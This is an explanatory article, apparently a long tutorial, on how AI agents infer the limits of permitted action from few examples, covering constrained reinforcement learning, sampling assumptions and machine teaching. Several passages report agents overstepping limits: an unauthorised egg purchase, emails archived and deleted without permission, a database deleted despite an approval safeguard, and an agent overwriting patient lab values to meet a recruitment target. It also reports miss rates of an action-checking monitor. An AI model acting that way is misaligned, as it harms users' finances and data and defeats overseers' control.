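# Teaching AI agents the limits of permitted action from a few examples

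## What a boundary on action is, and the two ways to get it wrong

In machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses its own actions to complete a task, such as a robot arm, a simulated car, or a language model with access to somebody's mailbox. The person who sets the task almost never states all the limits they have in mind. The agent therefore has to work out what it may do from the available evidence, which is often no more than a few recorded runs, corrections or past approvals. Most of the theory comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by collecting reward. The latest cases involve language models that hold real passwords and payment cards.

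An agent that orders supplies for an office has a spending limit, but nobody has told it what the limit is. Its records show five purchases that the office manager approved, for $12, $30, $45, $60 and $80. May the agent buy a toner cartridge that costs $95?

The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, such as what the office has run out of and how much money is left in the account. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as placing the order, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. *Reward* is a number that scores how well the task is going, such as a point for every shelf in stock. A *demonstration* is a recorded run of an expert doing the task within the limits. An approved purchase gives the same sort of information, since it marks one point within those limits. A *constraint* is a condition the agent must meet however much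 reward it would gain by breaking it. A penalty is weaker, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. The states and actions that meet every constraint make up the *permitted region*, and the *boundary* is the edge of that region.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a constraint as a set of forbidden state-action pairs. They start from a general-purpose model of a car, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Much of that range is unavailable to a particular car on a particular road. A speed limit rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a weak engine rules out every acceleration above 4 m/s². A constraint can also apply to a feature, which is a property of the state and action together. In the office, a ceiling on each order constrains actions, a spending freeze at the end of the quarter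 constrains states, and a ban on alcohol constrains a feature.

### Hard and soft limits

The standard model of choice under such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as below, apart from an extra term that keeps the policy somewhat random:

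$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \epsilon$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and c is a cost that registers violations. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible outcomes. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average cost at or below ε. A task with several constraints has a separate cost and ε for each.

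The constraint is hard when ε equals the lowest cost any run can have, which researchers usually set at zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero allows no violations. With a larger ε, the constraint is soft, and some runs may cost more than ε as long as the average does not. Suppose the office's real limit is $100 an order, the cost is the number of dollars above that, and each run consists of one order. An agent that spends $90 nineteen times out of twenty and $200 the twentieth time has an expected cost of $5, which satisfies a soft constraint with ε = 5 but violates a hard one.

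Some limits apply to an average. A department that may overspend in March if it saves in April has a soft constraint, and an agent that treated the monthly figure as a hard limit would reject good purchases. A rule against emailing the payroll file to strangers, however, must hold every time. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that most methods for safe reinforcement learning during live interaction solve the average version of the problem. A guarantee about the average still allows a serious violation at a single step. The paper's own formulation is stricter and requires a measure of violation to stay at or below zero at every step.

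### Too loose and too tight

An inferred boundary is *too loose* where it permits something forbidden and *too tight* where it forbids something permitted. If the office's limit is $100, an agent that infers a limit of $500 has drawn the boundary too loosely, and one that infers $80 has drawn it too tightly. The same boundary can also be wrong in both ways at once. If the true rule is "office supplies up to $100" and the agent infers "anything up to $80", it will refuse to buy the $95 toner but will buy a $60 bottle of wine.

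The obvious risk of a loose boundary is that the agent will do damage or spend money it shouldn't. In an account carried by the NZ Herald, a Washington Post journalist described asking Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator found some for $13.19 and bought them while the journalist was away from the computer, adding a tip and a priority fee on top of the delivery charges. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page gives the date of the incident as 7 February 2025 and the total bill as $31.43.

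An agent that oversteps can do harm even when nothing important is lost. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks her agent to suggest which emails she might archive or delete. The agent does so, but also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. She loses no important email, but she has less control over her mailbox than she thought, and in a professional setting she might have to answer for what the agent did. In a comparison of matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the unauthorised act would do direct harm and in 20.8% of runs where it would not, so counting only the cases with direct harm would miss many of the trespasses.

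An agent with too tight a boundary leaves work undone, or interrupts the user if it asks whenever it is unsure. Frequent interruptions can also make the boundary loose in practice, because the person approving the agent's actions stops reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment for the company, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each paid tester's session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers who had already seen fifty or more prompts blocked about 5% of these commands, less than a third of the rate early in a session.

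Reducing one error usually increases the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Its quick first filter, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A slower check on whatever the filter flagged reduced needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases. How far to lean towards either error depends on how much harm each would do in the case at hand. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic writes that "One approval isn't a pattern," and even five approvals may not establish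 one.

### Why the examples do not settle the answer

Five approvals at or below $80 are consistent with a limit of $80, $100 or $5,000 per order. They are also consistent with a monthly budget of $250 and no limit on single orders. The five purchases total $227, so the toner would exceed that budget. Or the manager may have no figure in mind and approve whatever the office needs, and nobody has yet needed anything that costs more than $80.

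That last possibility is a general nuisance: an expert may stay away from something because it is forbidden or because there is nothing to gain there. Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues note. Work on inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the name for inferring constraints from an expert's behaviour, therefore usually takes the reward as known. (Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward, has its own version of the trouble. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.)

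Even when the reward is known, many different forbidden areas can explain the same behavior. Suppose an agent moves through a grid three rows high and five columns wide, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and loses a point for each step. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and the goal is at the right end of the same row. The straight path takes four steps, but the expert goes up, along the top row and down again, which takes six, so something must be blocking the straight path. The expert does not enter eight cells: the three between start and goal, and the five in the bottom row. Any combination of those cells that includes at least one of the three between start and goal would explain the detour, which leaves 224 possible forbidden areas.

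Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and illustrate this with three different forbidden regions around one path. Closeness of fit is a poor way to choose between regions, because the region that fits best forbids everything nobody has tried. If only the centre cell is closed, eight paths tie for the shortest, and an expert who chose among them at random would take the observed one an eighth of the time. If all three cells in the way are closed, two paths tie, and the chance rises to a half. If every cell the expert did not enter is closed, only the observed path is left. By the same reasoning, the office agent would be limited to orders of exactly $12, $30, $45, $60 or $80.

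The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Scobee and Sastry favour constraints that rule out what an unconstrained agent would probably have done, and reject any that a demonstration contradicts. On the grid, the smallest sufficient set is a single cell in the middle row, but any of the three would do, so there is still a tie. Preferring the smallest set also tends to make the boundary too loose, because anything the expert had no occasion to avoid counts as permitted. On larger problems, finding the smallest set is intractable, according to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), so greedy methods add one constraint at a time instead of doing a full search.

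More demonstrations narrow the list of candidates, but safe demonstrations leave some distinctions hidden. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that a learner given such demonstrations recovers a set containing both the failures and the states from which failure has become unavoidable. A car heading for a wall ten metres away at 100 km/h has not yet crashed, but a careful driver avoids that state as well as the crash, so a learner cannot distinguish the two from the demonstrations. It also cannot tell what an expert is forbidden to do from what the expert is unable to do. If the expert never exceeds a certain speed, the reason could be a speed limit or a weak engine.

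### Limits never shown and limits ignored

In the cases so far, the agent had to guess at a limit that nobody showed it. Agents also break limits they have been shown, and better examples are unlikely to prevent that.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, in two versions that differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired runs without the passage and 0.0% of those with it, so its errors in these runs came from failing to work out the limit.

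By contrast, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, wrote the limits into the agent's instructions and then added pressure to hit a target. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 people a day, all of whom meet the medical criteria. The database holds only 30 patients who qualify, plus 25 whose lab value of 10.5 is just above the cut-off of 10.0. One model attributed the 25 values to data-entry errors and overwrote them. Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%. Models that later reviewed their own runs often judged them unethical, so ignorance of the rule is a poor explanation for the violations. Pressure can also come from sources other than a target. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026),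 longer tasks and unreliable tools made planning agents miss more of the user's explicit requirements.

Real incidents are often harder to classify. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The company recovered the data, but the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the agent had disregarded a safeguard against running destructive commands without the user's approval. The agent seems to have been shown a limit and ignored it. The egg purchase is a mixed case, because the journalist never told Operator not to buy, but OpenAI's own safeguards required it to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and it did not.

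### When to write the limit down

People leave limits to inference partly because they cannot put them into words. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars changes with speed, traffic and weather. Often people don't bother to write limits down, and Qu and colleagues observe that users rarely list what is off limits. Those who try will miss some. Writing a limit down is better when it is clear and stable and a breach would do serious harm, especially if something other than the agent can enforce it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a rule in a plain-language instruction file is easy to write but depends on the model's compliance, whereas permissions in an access-management system are backed by an existing identity service. A company card that declines any charge above $100 would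 settle the question of the toner, but it would also pay for the $60 bottle of wine, so the agent would still have only the five approvals to guide it on the wine.

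## How many examples are needed, and which ones to choose

The agent can generalize from five approvals if it assumes what form the rule takes. Suppose it knows that the office manager caps the price of each order, and only the amount of the cap is unknown. Since the $80 purchase was approved, the cap must be at least $80, so an order for $37 is also allowed, even though nobody has placed one.

### The tightest fit and its error

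An agent that permits only orders up to the largest approved amount is using the *tightest fit*. If the rule is a ceiling and the manager approved nothing by mistake, the agent's boundary can be too tight but not too loose, and the likely size of that error is easy to calculate.

Call the true limit L and the largest of n examples M. The agent wrongly forbids everything between M and L, which is a share 1 − M/L of the permitted range. Suppose the examples are independent draws, spread evenly over that range. The missed share is larger than e only if every example falls in the bottom 1 − e of the range. Each one does so with probability 1 − e, so

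$$\Pr(\text{missed share} > e) = (1-e)^n$$

With n examples, the agent misses an average of 1/(n + 1) of the permitted range, which is a sixth for five examples. Setting (1 − e)⁵ to 0.05 gives e = 0.45, so one time in twenty an agent with five examples misses more than 45%. To be 95% sure of missing less than 5%, it needs 59 examples, and to be equally sure of missing less than 2.5%, it needs 119. In the office, the limit would have to be about $146 for the chance of seeing five purchases all at or below $80 to fall to one in twenty.

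The formula still holds when prices are not evenly spread, for example when most purchases are cheap, as long as "share" means the share of future permitted orders and those orders arise in the same way as the examples did. The last condition fails when the office has bought stationery all year and now needs furniture.

Multiplying the boundary by 6/5 would make up for the average shortfall, but it would also put the boundary above the true limit about 60% of the time, whereas the original boundary is never too high. Here it would raise the boundary from $80 to $96, which would just let the $95 toner through.

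Extra limits make the tightest fit much worse. Suppose the manager also caps parcel weight and delivery time, and the three features vary independently. With five examples, the tightest fit then leaves out 42% of the permitted orders on average, because an order must fall within the range already seen for all three features. With ten such limits, it leaves out 84%.

### How the examples came about

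The calculation so far gives the size of the gap above $80. To estimate how likely the toner is to fall within the true limit, the agent also needs some candidate limits and an assumption about how the five purchases got into the record.

Suppose the limit is equally likely beforehand to be $80, $100, $150, $200 or $500, and the purchases are random draws from the permitted range. If the limit were $500, each purchase would have only a 16% chance of being $80 or less, and five in a row would be that small about once in 9,500 tries. In general, the probability of any particular set of n examples is proportional to 1/Lⁿ, provided that the limit L allows them all. Each example therefore makes the smaller regions that allow it more probable relative to the larger ones. The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths call this the *size principle*.

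If the purchases are what the office happened to need, the record would be the same under every limit that allows it, so the five candidate limits stay equally likely.

| Candidate limit | Chance that five random draws all stay at or below $80 | Probability of this limit, if the purchases are random draws | Probability of this limit, if the purchases follow need |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 100% | 72% | 20% |
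| $100 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| $150 | 4% | 3% | 20% |
| $200 | 1% | 0.7% | 20% |
| $500 | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 20% |

The toner is within every candidate limit except $80. Given the same five receipts, its chance of being permitted is therefore 28% on the first assumption and 80% on the second. Five more approvals below $80 would lower the first figure to 10% and leave the second unchanged.

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) uses the standard names for the two assumptions, *strong sampling* and *weak sampling*. In strong sampling, the examples are drawn from inside the permitted region. In weak sampling, something unrelated to the rule produces the cases, and the rule only labels them as permitted or forbidden. A log of past approvals is closer to weak sampling, because the need for purchases such as printer toner doesn't depend on the manager's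 limit. An agent that applies the size principle to such a log will draw its boundary too tightly and become more confident in it with every routine purchase. But if somebody recorded demonstrations to cover the full range of what is allowed, the absence of anything above $80 is evidence about the limit, and an agent that ignores it will draw its boundary too loosely.

People seem to follow the size principle to some extent. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for it across varied datasets. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006), people followed it more often when they knew that the examples came from inside the category, though not consistently.

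The answer also depends on the list of candidate limits. If any limit is possible, and one between $100 and $200 is as likely as one between $200 and $400, the toner's chance under random draws rises from 28% to 42%. That is smaller than the shift from 28% to 80%, so an agent with a short record should probably put more effort into finding out where the record came from than into refining its list.

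### Boundaries that permitted examples cannot settle

An upper limit is easy to learn from examples of permitted actions, but an agent cannot learn some other kinds of boundary from such examples alone, however many it collects. Theorists have been working out which kinds since the 1960s.

In his 1967 work, E. Mark Gold considered a learner that sees an endless series of grammatical sentences from a language and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language. He showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The same problem would arise for an agent buying from an endless catalogue if the manager's rule might be any finite list of products or might be "buy whatever you like". An agent that never moves from "the products approved so far" to "anything" fails when everything is allowed. But if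 it makes that move when the approved products were the whole list, no later approval will reveal the mistake.

Gold set no limit on how many examples a learner may need, but Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory requires a good answer after a limited number. According to *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026), Valiant's original model differs from the one that textbooks now credit to him. The textbook learner sees both permitted and forbidden examples and may make a few errors of either kind. Valiant's learner sees only permitted examples, can ask whether a particular case is allowed, and must never permit anything forbidden. A cautious agent with a log of approvals and a manager who answers questions is in a similar position.

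If such a learner cannot ask questions, its best strategy is a general version of the tightest fit, which permits only the actions that every rule consistent with the examples permits. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, call this set of actions the *closure* of the examples. The true rule is one of the consistent rules, so the closure never includes a forbidden action. Whether it grows to fill most of the permitted region depends on the family of possible rules.

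For rules that set a separate range for each feature, the closure is the smallest box around the examples, which is itself a rule of the same kind. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists other families with this property, including rules with several conditions that must all hold, each allowing a few alternatives ("the supplier is A or B").

The method fails once two features can trade off against each other, as when the manager accepts a higher price for faster delivery at some unknown rate. The boundary is then a sloping line. Suppose the possible orders, plotted by price and delivery time, lie around a circle. A straight line can separate any one order from all the others. After a hundred approvals, each remaining order could still be the forbidden one, so an agent that must let nothing forbidden through has to refuse them all. Allowing a few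 errors does not help, because the forbidden order might be the one that comes up most often. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, summarize the classical results as showing that almost no interesting family of rules is learnable from permitted examples alone.

Whether a family of rules can be learned depends on its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can divide into permitted and forbidden in every possible way. With both permitted and forbidden examples, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With permitted examples only, it is learnable exactly when the VC dimension stays finite after every overlap between the rules is added to the family. Ceilings meet this condition because the overlap of two ceilings is the lower one, but sloping lines do not, because their overlaps include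 polygons with any number of sides, which can pick out any selection of points on a circle.

Some of these families become learnable when the learner can ask about particular cases. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues prove that such a learner can learn sloping boundaries in any number of dimensions. But they also give a very simple family that it still can't learn, in which everything is allowed except perhaps one thing. When there are infinitely many possible actions, asking about them one by one will almost never find the exception. Many real permissions have this form, such as "tidy the folder, but leave the signed contract alone". A single example of the forbidden action would identify the exception, and so would a sentence from the manager.

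A record of ordinary requests can also help, even if nobody has marked which ones were allowed. Lee and colleagues show that every family of rules with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable if the agent has such a record and real requests are never concentrated where the record has almost none. The number of approved examples the agent needs then grows with the VC dimension and with 1/e². Picking just any rule that fits the examples still fails, so they use a more cautious procedure.

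The agent may also have to act without choosing a single rule. Suppose the manager allows either everything from supplier A or everything from supplier B, and both suppliers sell all the products approved so far. The closure is the set of products that both sell, which is safe and includes everything approved so far. If the agent must choose A or B, it can only guess at random. Ben-David and colleagues prove that requiring the learner to choose one rule from the family reduces the set of learnable families, although it makes no difference when the learner sees both permitted and forbidden examples. They also found families that a learner can handle under this requirement only if it makes some of its choices at random.

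### Examples that somebody chose

So far the learner has taken whatever examples turn up, but a person who knows the limit can do much better by choosing them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) considers a single threshold with no labelling errors. Reducing the error to e takes a number of random labelled examples proportional to 1/e, but if the learner chooses which examples to ask about, the number is proportional only to log(1/e). *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) adds that a teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples for any e, one on each side of it. An agent would have to ask nine questions to find a limit between $0 and $500 to the nearest dollar, whereas a manager who knows that the limit is $100 can teach it with two examples, by approving an order for $100 and refusing one for $101.

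Shafto and his co-authors modelled what happens when the learner knows that a teacher picked the examples. Write d for the examples and h for the rule:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)^{\alpha},\qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right rule, and α sets how strongly. The learner favours rules for which a helpful teacher would have picked these examples. Each equation depends on the other, so solving them means alternating between the two until the results stop changing.

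A test of the model used a game in which a teacher who knows the position of a rectangle on a board marks points inside or outside it to help a learner locate it. Seventy-three students took part, 18 of them as teachers. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points teachers placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of the points they placed outside were in the band nearest its edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points at the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves and then found out whether they were inside did not.

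The effect was less reliable when one point was inside and the other outside. Only the students who had first played the teacher tended to treat the inside point as a corner. In a second experiment, 84 people saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Those who thought a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths than those who thought the lines were chosen at random.

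This gives a third reading of the office receipts. A manager who had picked five purchases to teach a limit of $100 would have included one for about $100. If the agent has good reason to think the manager chose the receipts to teach the limit, it should put the limit at about $80 and not buy the toner.

In longer demonstrations, too, people act differently when they are teaching than when they are only doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) had 60 people move across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points. Half the participants just did the task. The other half were told that someone would watch their route and then use what it revealed on a different grid.

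People doing the task took efficient routes, which gave an observer little information about the coloured tiles they skipped. People showing the task went out of their way to cross several kinds of safe tile, stayed on safe colours when white tiles were available, and sometimes looped back and forth where two safe colours met. The detours earned nothing on the grid, but they helped an observer learn what was allowed. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teaching routes, even though it treated them as ordinary attempts to do the task.

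Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to choose a small teaching set by computer. They describe each state by its features and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them. When the expert takes action a in state s, the learner can infer that a is at least as good as every alternative b:

$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\left(\mu^{(s,a)}-\mu^{(s,b)}\right)\ge 0$$

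Here **w** is the vector of unknown weights, and μ is the expected count of each feature after the expert takes that action and then carries on as usual. Each inequality rules out some of the possible rewards. The full policy implies a set of these inequalities, many of them redundant. The algorithm discards the redundant ones, then repeatedly adds the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities, until none are missing.

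How much a demonstration reveals can depend heavily on where it starts. In a six-cell example, a route from one cell shows that grey cells are no better than white ones, but doesn't rule out that the two are equally bad. A single route from the top right corner, on which the expert steers around the grey cell, would reveal as much as the expert's entire policy.

On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features each, the algorithm chose 17 single-step demonstrations on average, and a learner trained on them picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method stopped once its estimate of the remaining uncertainty no longer fell. It chose about eight demonstrations, and the learner picked a wrong action in 19% of states. The new algorithm also finished in about a second, while the earlier method took nearly three hours.

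These results are for learning rewards, and the algorithm requires the right policy before it can choose demonstrations. For limits, an expert's detours are further evidence when they lower its reward. Brown and Niekum also built a learner that looks for rewards under which the demonstrations are both optimal and informative. It learned a ball-sorting task from fewer demonstrations than a standard learner did. One setting controls how strongly the learner assumes that the demonstrator is teaching, and with the setting at zero, the learner reduces to the standard method. The setting should be low for an agent learning from ordinary logs.

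### Putting together a teaching set

People do not always pick the most useful examples unprompted. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) watched people teach a robot a single threshold and identified three strategies. According to the slides for *A Computational Teaching Theory*, none of the teachers started at the boundary, even though two examples there would have been enough. The students in the rectangle game came closer to the ideal, perhaps because they could give at most three examples. People collecting examples for an agent should probably ask for boundary cases, such as the most expensive order someone would approve and the cheapest they would refuse.

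An agent that sees $100 approved and $101 refused can tell that the ceiling is $100, whether the examples arose from need, arose by chance or were chosen by a teacher. With approvals alone, however many there are, it would have to guess how the examples arose. Much of the advantage comes from the refusal, and later corrections can supply refusals too.

The two halves of a pair should differ in one respect only. If the manager approves $100 of printer paper and refuses $101 of coffee, the agent cannot tell whether the price or the coffee was the problem. Four examples are enough to teach "office supplies up to $100", if the agent already has a sensible idea of what counts as office supplies:

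| Order | Manager's answer | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of printer paper, supplier A, Monday | Approved | The ceiling is at least $100 |
| $101 of printer paper, supplier A, Monday | Refused | The ceiling is below $101 |
| $4 of pens, supplier B, Thursday | Approved | Neither the supplier, the day nor the type of stationery matters |
| $4 of coffee, supplier B, Thursday | Refused | Coffee does not count as office supplies |

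The third row is there for variety. An agent that fits its examples as tightly as possible will treat anything they have in common as a condition, including things the manager never thought about. Suppose each order has 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as likely to be yes as no. Each feature has a 1 in 16 chance of being the same in all five random approvals, so the agent will pick up 1.25 false conditions on average. Lopsided features are more likely to produce false conditions. If 90% of orders go to the same supplier, there is a 59% chance that all five approvals do, and the agent may conclude that no other supplier is allowed. Two approvals chosen to differ in every irrelevant feature remove all these false conditions.

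Nobody has to carry out the forbidden example in a pair. A described order that the manager would refuse teaches the agent as much as a real one, and for a robot arm, a simulated collision costs much less than a real one. The labels need care, because a wrong label on a boundary example shifts the boundary, whereas a mistaken approval at $30 would change nothing.

A manager with no exact limit in mind cannot give two examples one dollar apart, but can usually name an amount they would certainly approve and another they would certainly refuse. If those amounts are $90 and $150, the toner's price falls between them, and whether the agent should buy it depends on how the harm of making a purchase the manager would refuse compares with the harm of skipping one they would approve.

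## Inferring what is forbidden from what an expert avoids

The office's receipts show what the manager approved, but not which options buyers passed over. Suppose the $45 purchase was a box of paper, and a discount website was selling the same box for $30 that day. A buyer who wanted to save money and was free to use the website would have bought it there. The agent therefore has some evidence that the website is off limits, even though the receipts contain no refusal.

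Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a general method for inferring what is forbidden from what an expert avoids. The learner is given the reward, works out how an agent with no limits would pursue it, and compares that with what the expert did. If the expert passed up an available path with a higher reward, something on that path is probably forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it. The learner trains in a simulator without the lion, so it can infer the danger only from the expert's choice of the longer route.

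The inference is reliable only if the reward is accurate. If the website's paper jams the printer, a learner that considers only price will wrongly infer that the website is banned, when the expert prefers better paper. One safeguard is to learn the reward from behaviour recorded before the limit existed, as Scobee and Sastry did in an experiment with people walking around an obstacle.

### How much a detour proves

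A path that pays better may contain many states and actions that the expert avoided, and any of them could be the forbidden one. An earlier method by Glen Chou and colleagues could list the possibilities but had no principled way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry rank them by how probable each would make the demonstrations. For this they need a model of an expert who usually, but not always, picks a good route. They use the *maximum-entropy model*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008:

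$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } \xi \text{ meets every constraint in } C,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here ξ is a complete route, R(ξ) is its total reward, and C is the set of constraints. Z(C) is the sum of e^{βR(ξ)} over all routes that C permits, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how closely the expert pursues reward. When β is zero, the expert chooses at random, and as β grows, the expert more reliably chooses the best route.

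In a hypothetical example, three routes have rewards of −4, −5 and −6, and an expert takes the −5 route three times. With β = 1, each extra point of reward makes the expert about 2.7 times as likely to choose a route.

| Forbidden routes | Chance of the middle route on one trip | Likelihood of all three trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.015 |
| The worst (−6) | 27% | 0.019 |
| The best (−4) | 73% | 0.39 |
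| The best and the worst | 100% | 1 |

The expert's behaviour is 27 times as likely if we assume that the best route is forbidden. Assuming that only the worst route is forbidden barely changes the likelihood, because few experts would have taken that route anyway.

But the last row has the highest likelihood, and the same thing happens in every problem of this kind. The likelihood of N demonstrations is the product of their e^{βR} terms divided by Z(C) to the power N. The demonstrations fix the product, so constraints can change only Z(C). Banning something the expert did not do makes Z(C) smaller or leaves it unchanged, so the best-fitting set of constraints forbids everything that was not demonstrated.

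The learner needs a limit on how many constraints it adds. A simple method, which Liu and colleagues include in their survey of the field, is to subtract a fixed penalty α from the log-likelihood for each constraint. In the example, the log-likelihood is −4.22 with no constraints, −0.94 with the best route forbidden and 0 with both forbidden. With any penalty between 0.94 and 3.28, the learner forbids the best route and leaves the worst one open. With a smaller penalty it forbids both, and with a larger one it forbids neither.

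The penalty works like a prior belief that constraints are rare. With α = 2, the learner forbids the best route only after seeing two trips along the middle one, and forbids the worst route as well only after seeing seven. Seven such trips are some evidence that the worst route is forbidden, because an expert who was free to take it would avoid it seven times in a row only 11% of the time.

A more dependable expert makes the choice easier. With β = 3, forbidding the best route raises the likelihood of the three trips from 0.0001 to 0.86. Forbidding the worst route can then add little, so a wide range of penalties gives the right answer.

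### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm builds the set of constraints one piece at a time, where each piece forbids a single state, action or feature:

1. Work out how an expert would behave under the constraints found so far. For every candidate constraint, calculate the probability that the expert's route would break it.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
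3. Add the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
4. Repeat until the next addition would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

In the three-route example, the algorithm first rules out the best route, which an unconstrained expert would take 67% of the time, compared with 9% for the worst. Choosing greedily can miss the best combination, but two greedy choices rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would, three rule out at least 70% of what the best trio would, and any larger number rule out at least 63% of what the best set of that size would.

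The algorithm measures fit by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the distribution of routes in the demonstrations and the distribution the model predicts. The divergence is zero when the two match. For the three routes, it starts at 1.41, falls to 0.31 when the best route is forbidden, and reaches zero when the other unused route is forbidden too. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the algorithm after one constraint, while the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments would let it forbid both routes.

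They chose this measure because, unlike the likelihood, it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. This is a drawback when examples are few, because one trip along the middle route leads to the same constraints as a hundred trips.

The three-by-five grid from the first section shows how far a single demonstration can mislead the algorithm. The expert went up, along the top row and down again, and closing any one of the three cells between start and goal would explain the detour. If the expert always takes a shortest path and picks at random when several tie, closing the centre cell leaves eight shortest paths, while closing a cell next to the start or the goal leaves six, so the algorithm closes one of those two. It then closes the other, which leaves two paths, one along the top and one along the bottom. Closing a cell in the bottom row would reduce the divergence by another 0.69,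 far above the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm does that too. The learner now treats the bottom row as blocked, although the expert may have chosen the top row at random.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. It correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The experts were heading from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, so they would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. Missing the ban did no harm on that task but might on another. With fewer demonstrations, a larger share of the inferred constraints was false. With fewer than ten and a very low threshold, the model could fit the demonstrations closely and still contain many false constraints.

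In the walking experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm found enough of the obstacle to make walking through it unlikely, but it missed some of its squares and marked three clear squares as forbidden. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, but it would probably also have marked more clear squares as forbidden.

The method also requires every demonstration to obey the rules. Step 2 discards any constraint that a demonstration breaks, so one speeding driver among a hundred careful ones prevents the learner from finding the speed limit.

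### Replacing the list with a neural network

Checking candidates one by one requires a finite list of states and actions and knowledge of how each action changes the state. A walking robot has a continuous range of positions and speeds, and its designers may have no exact model of how it moves. Malik and colleagues therefore train a neural network, ζ, that gives every state-action pair a feasibility score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A route's score is the product of the scores of its steps. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating ζ.

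To update the policy, the learner takes the current scores as given and solves the constrained task:

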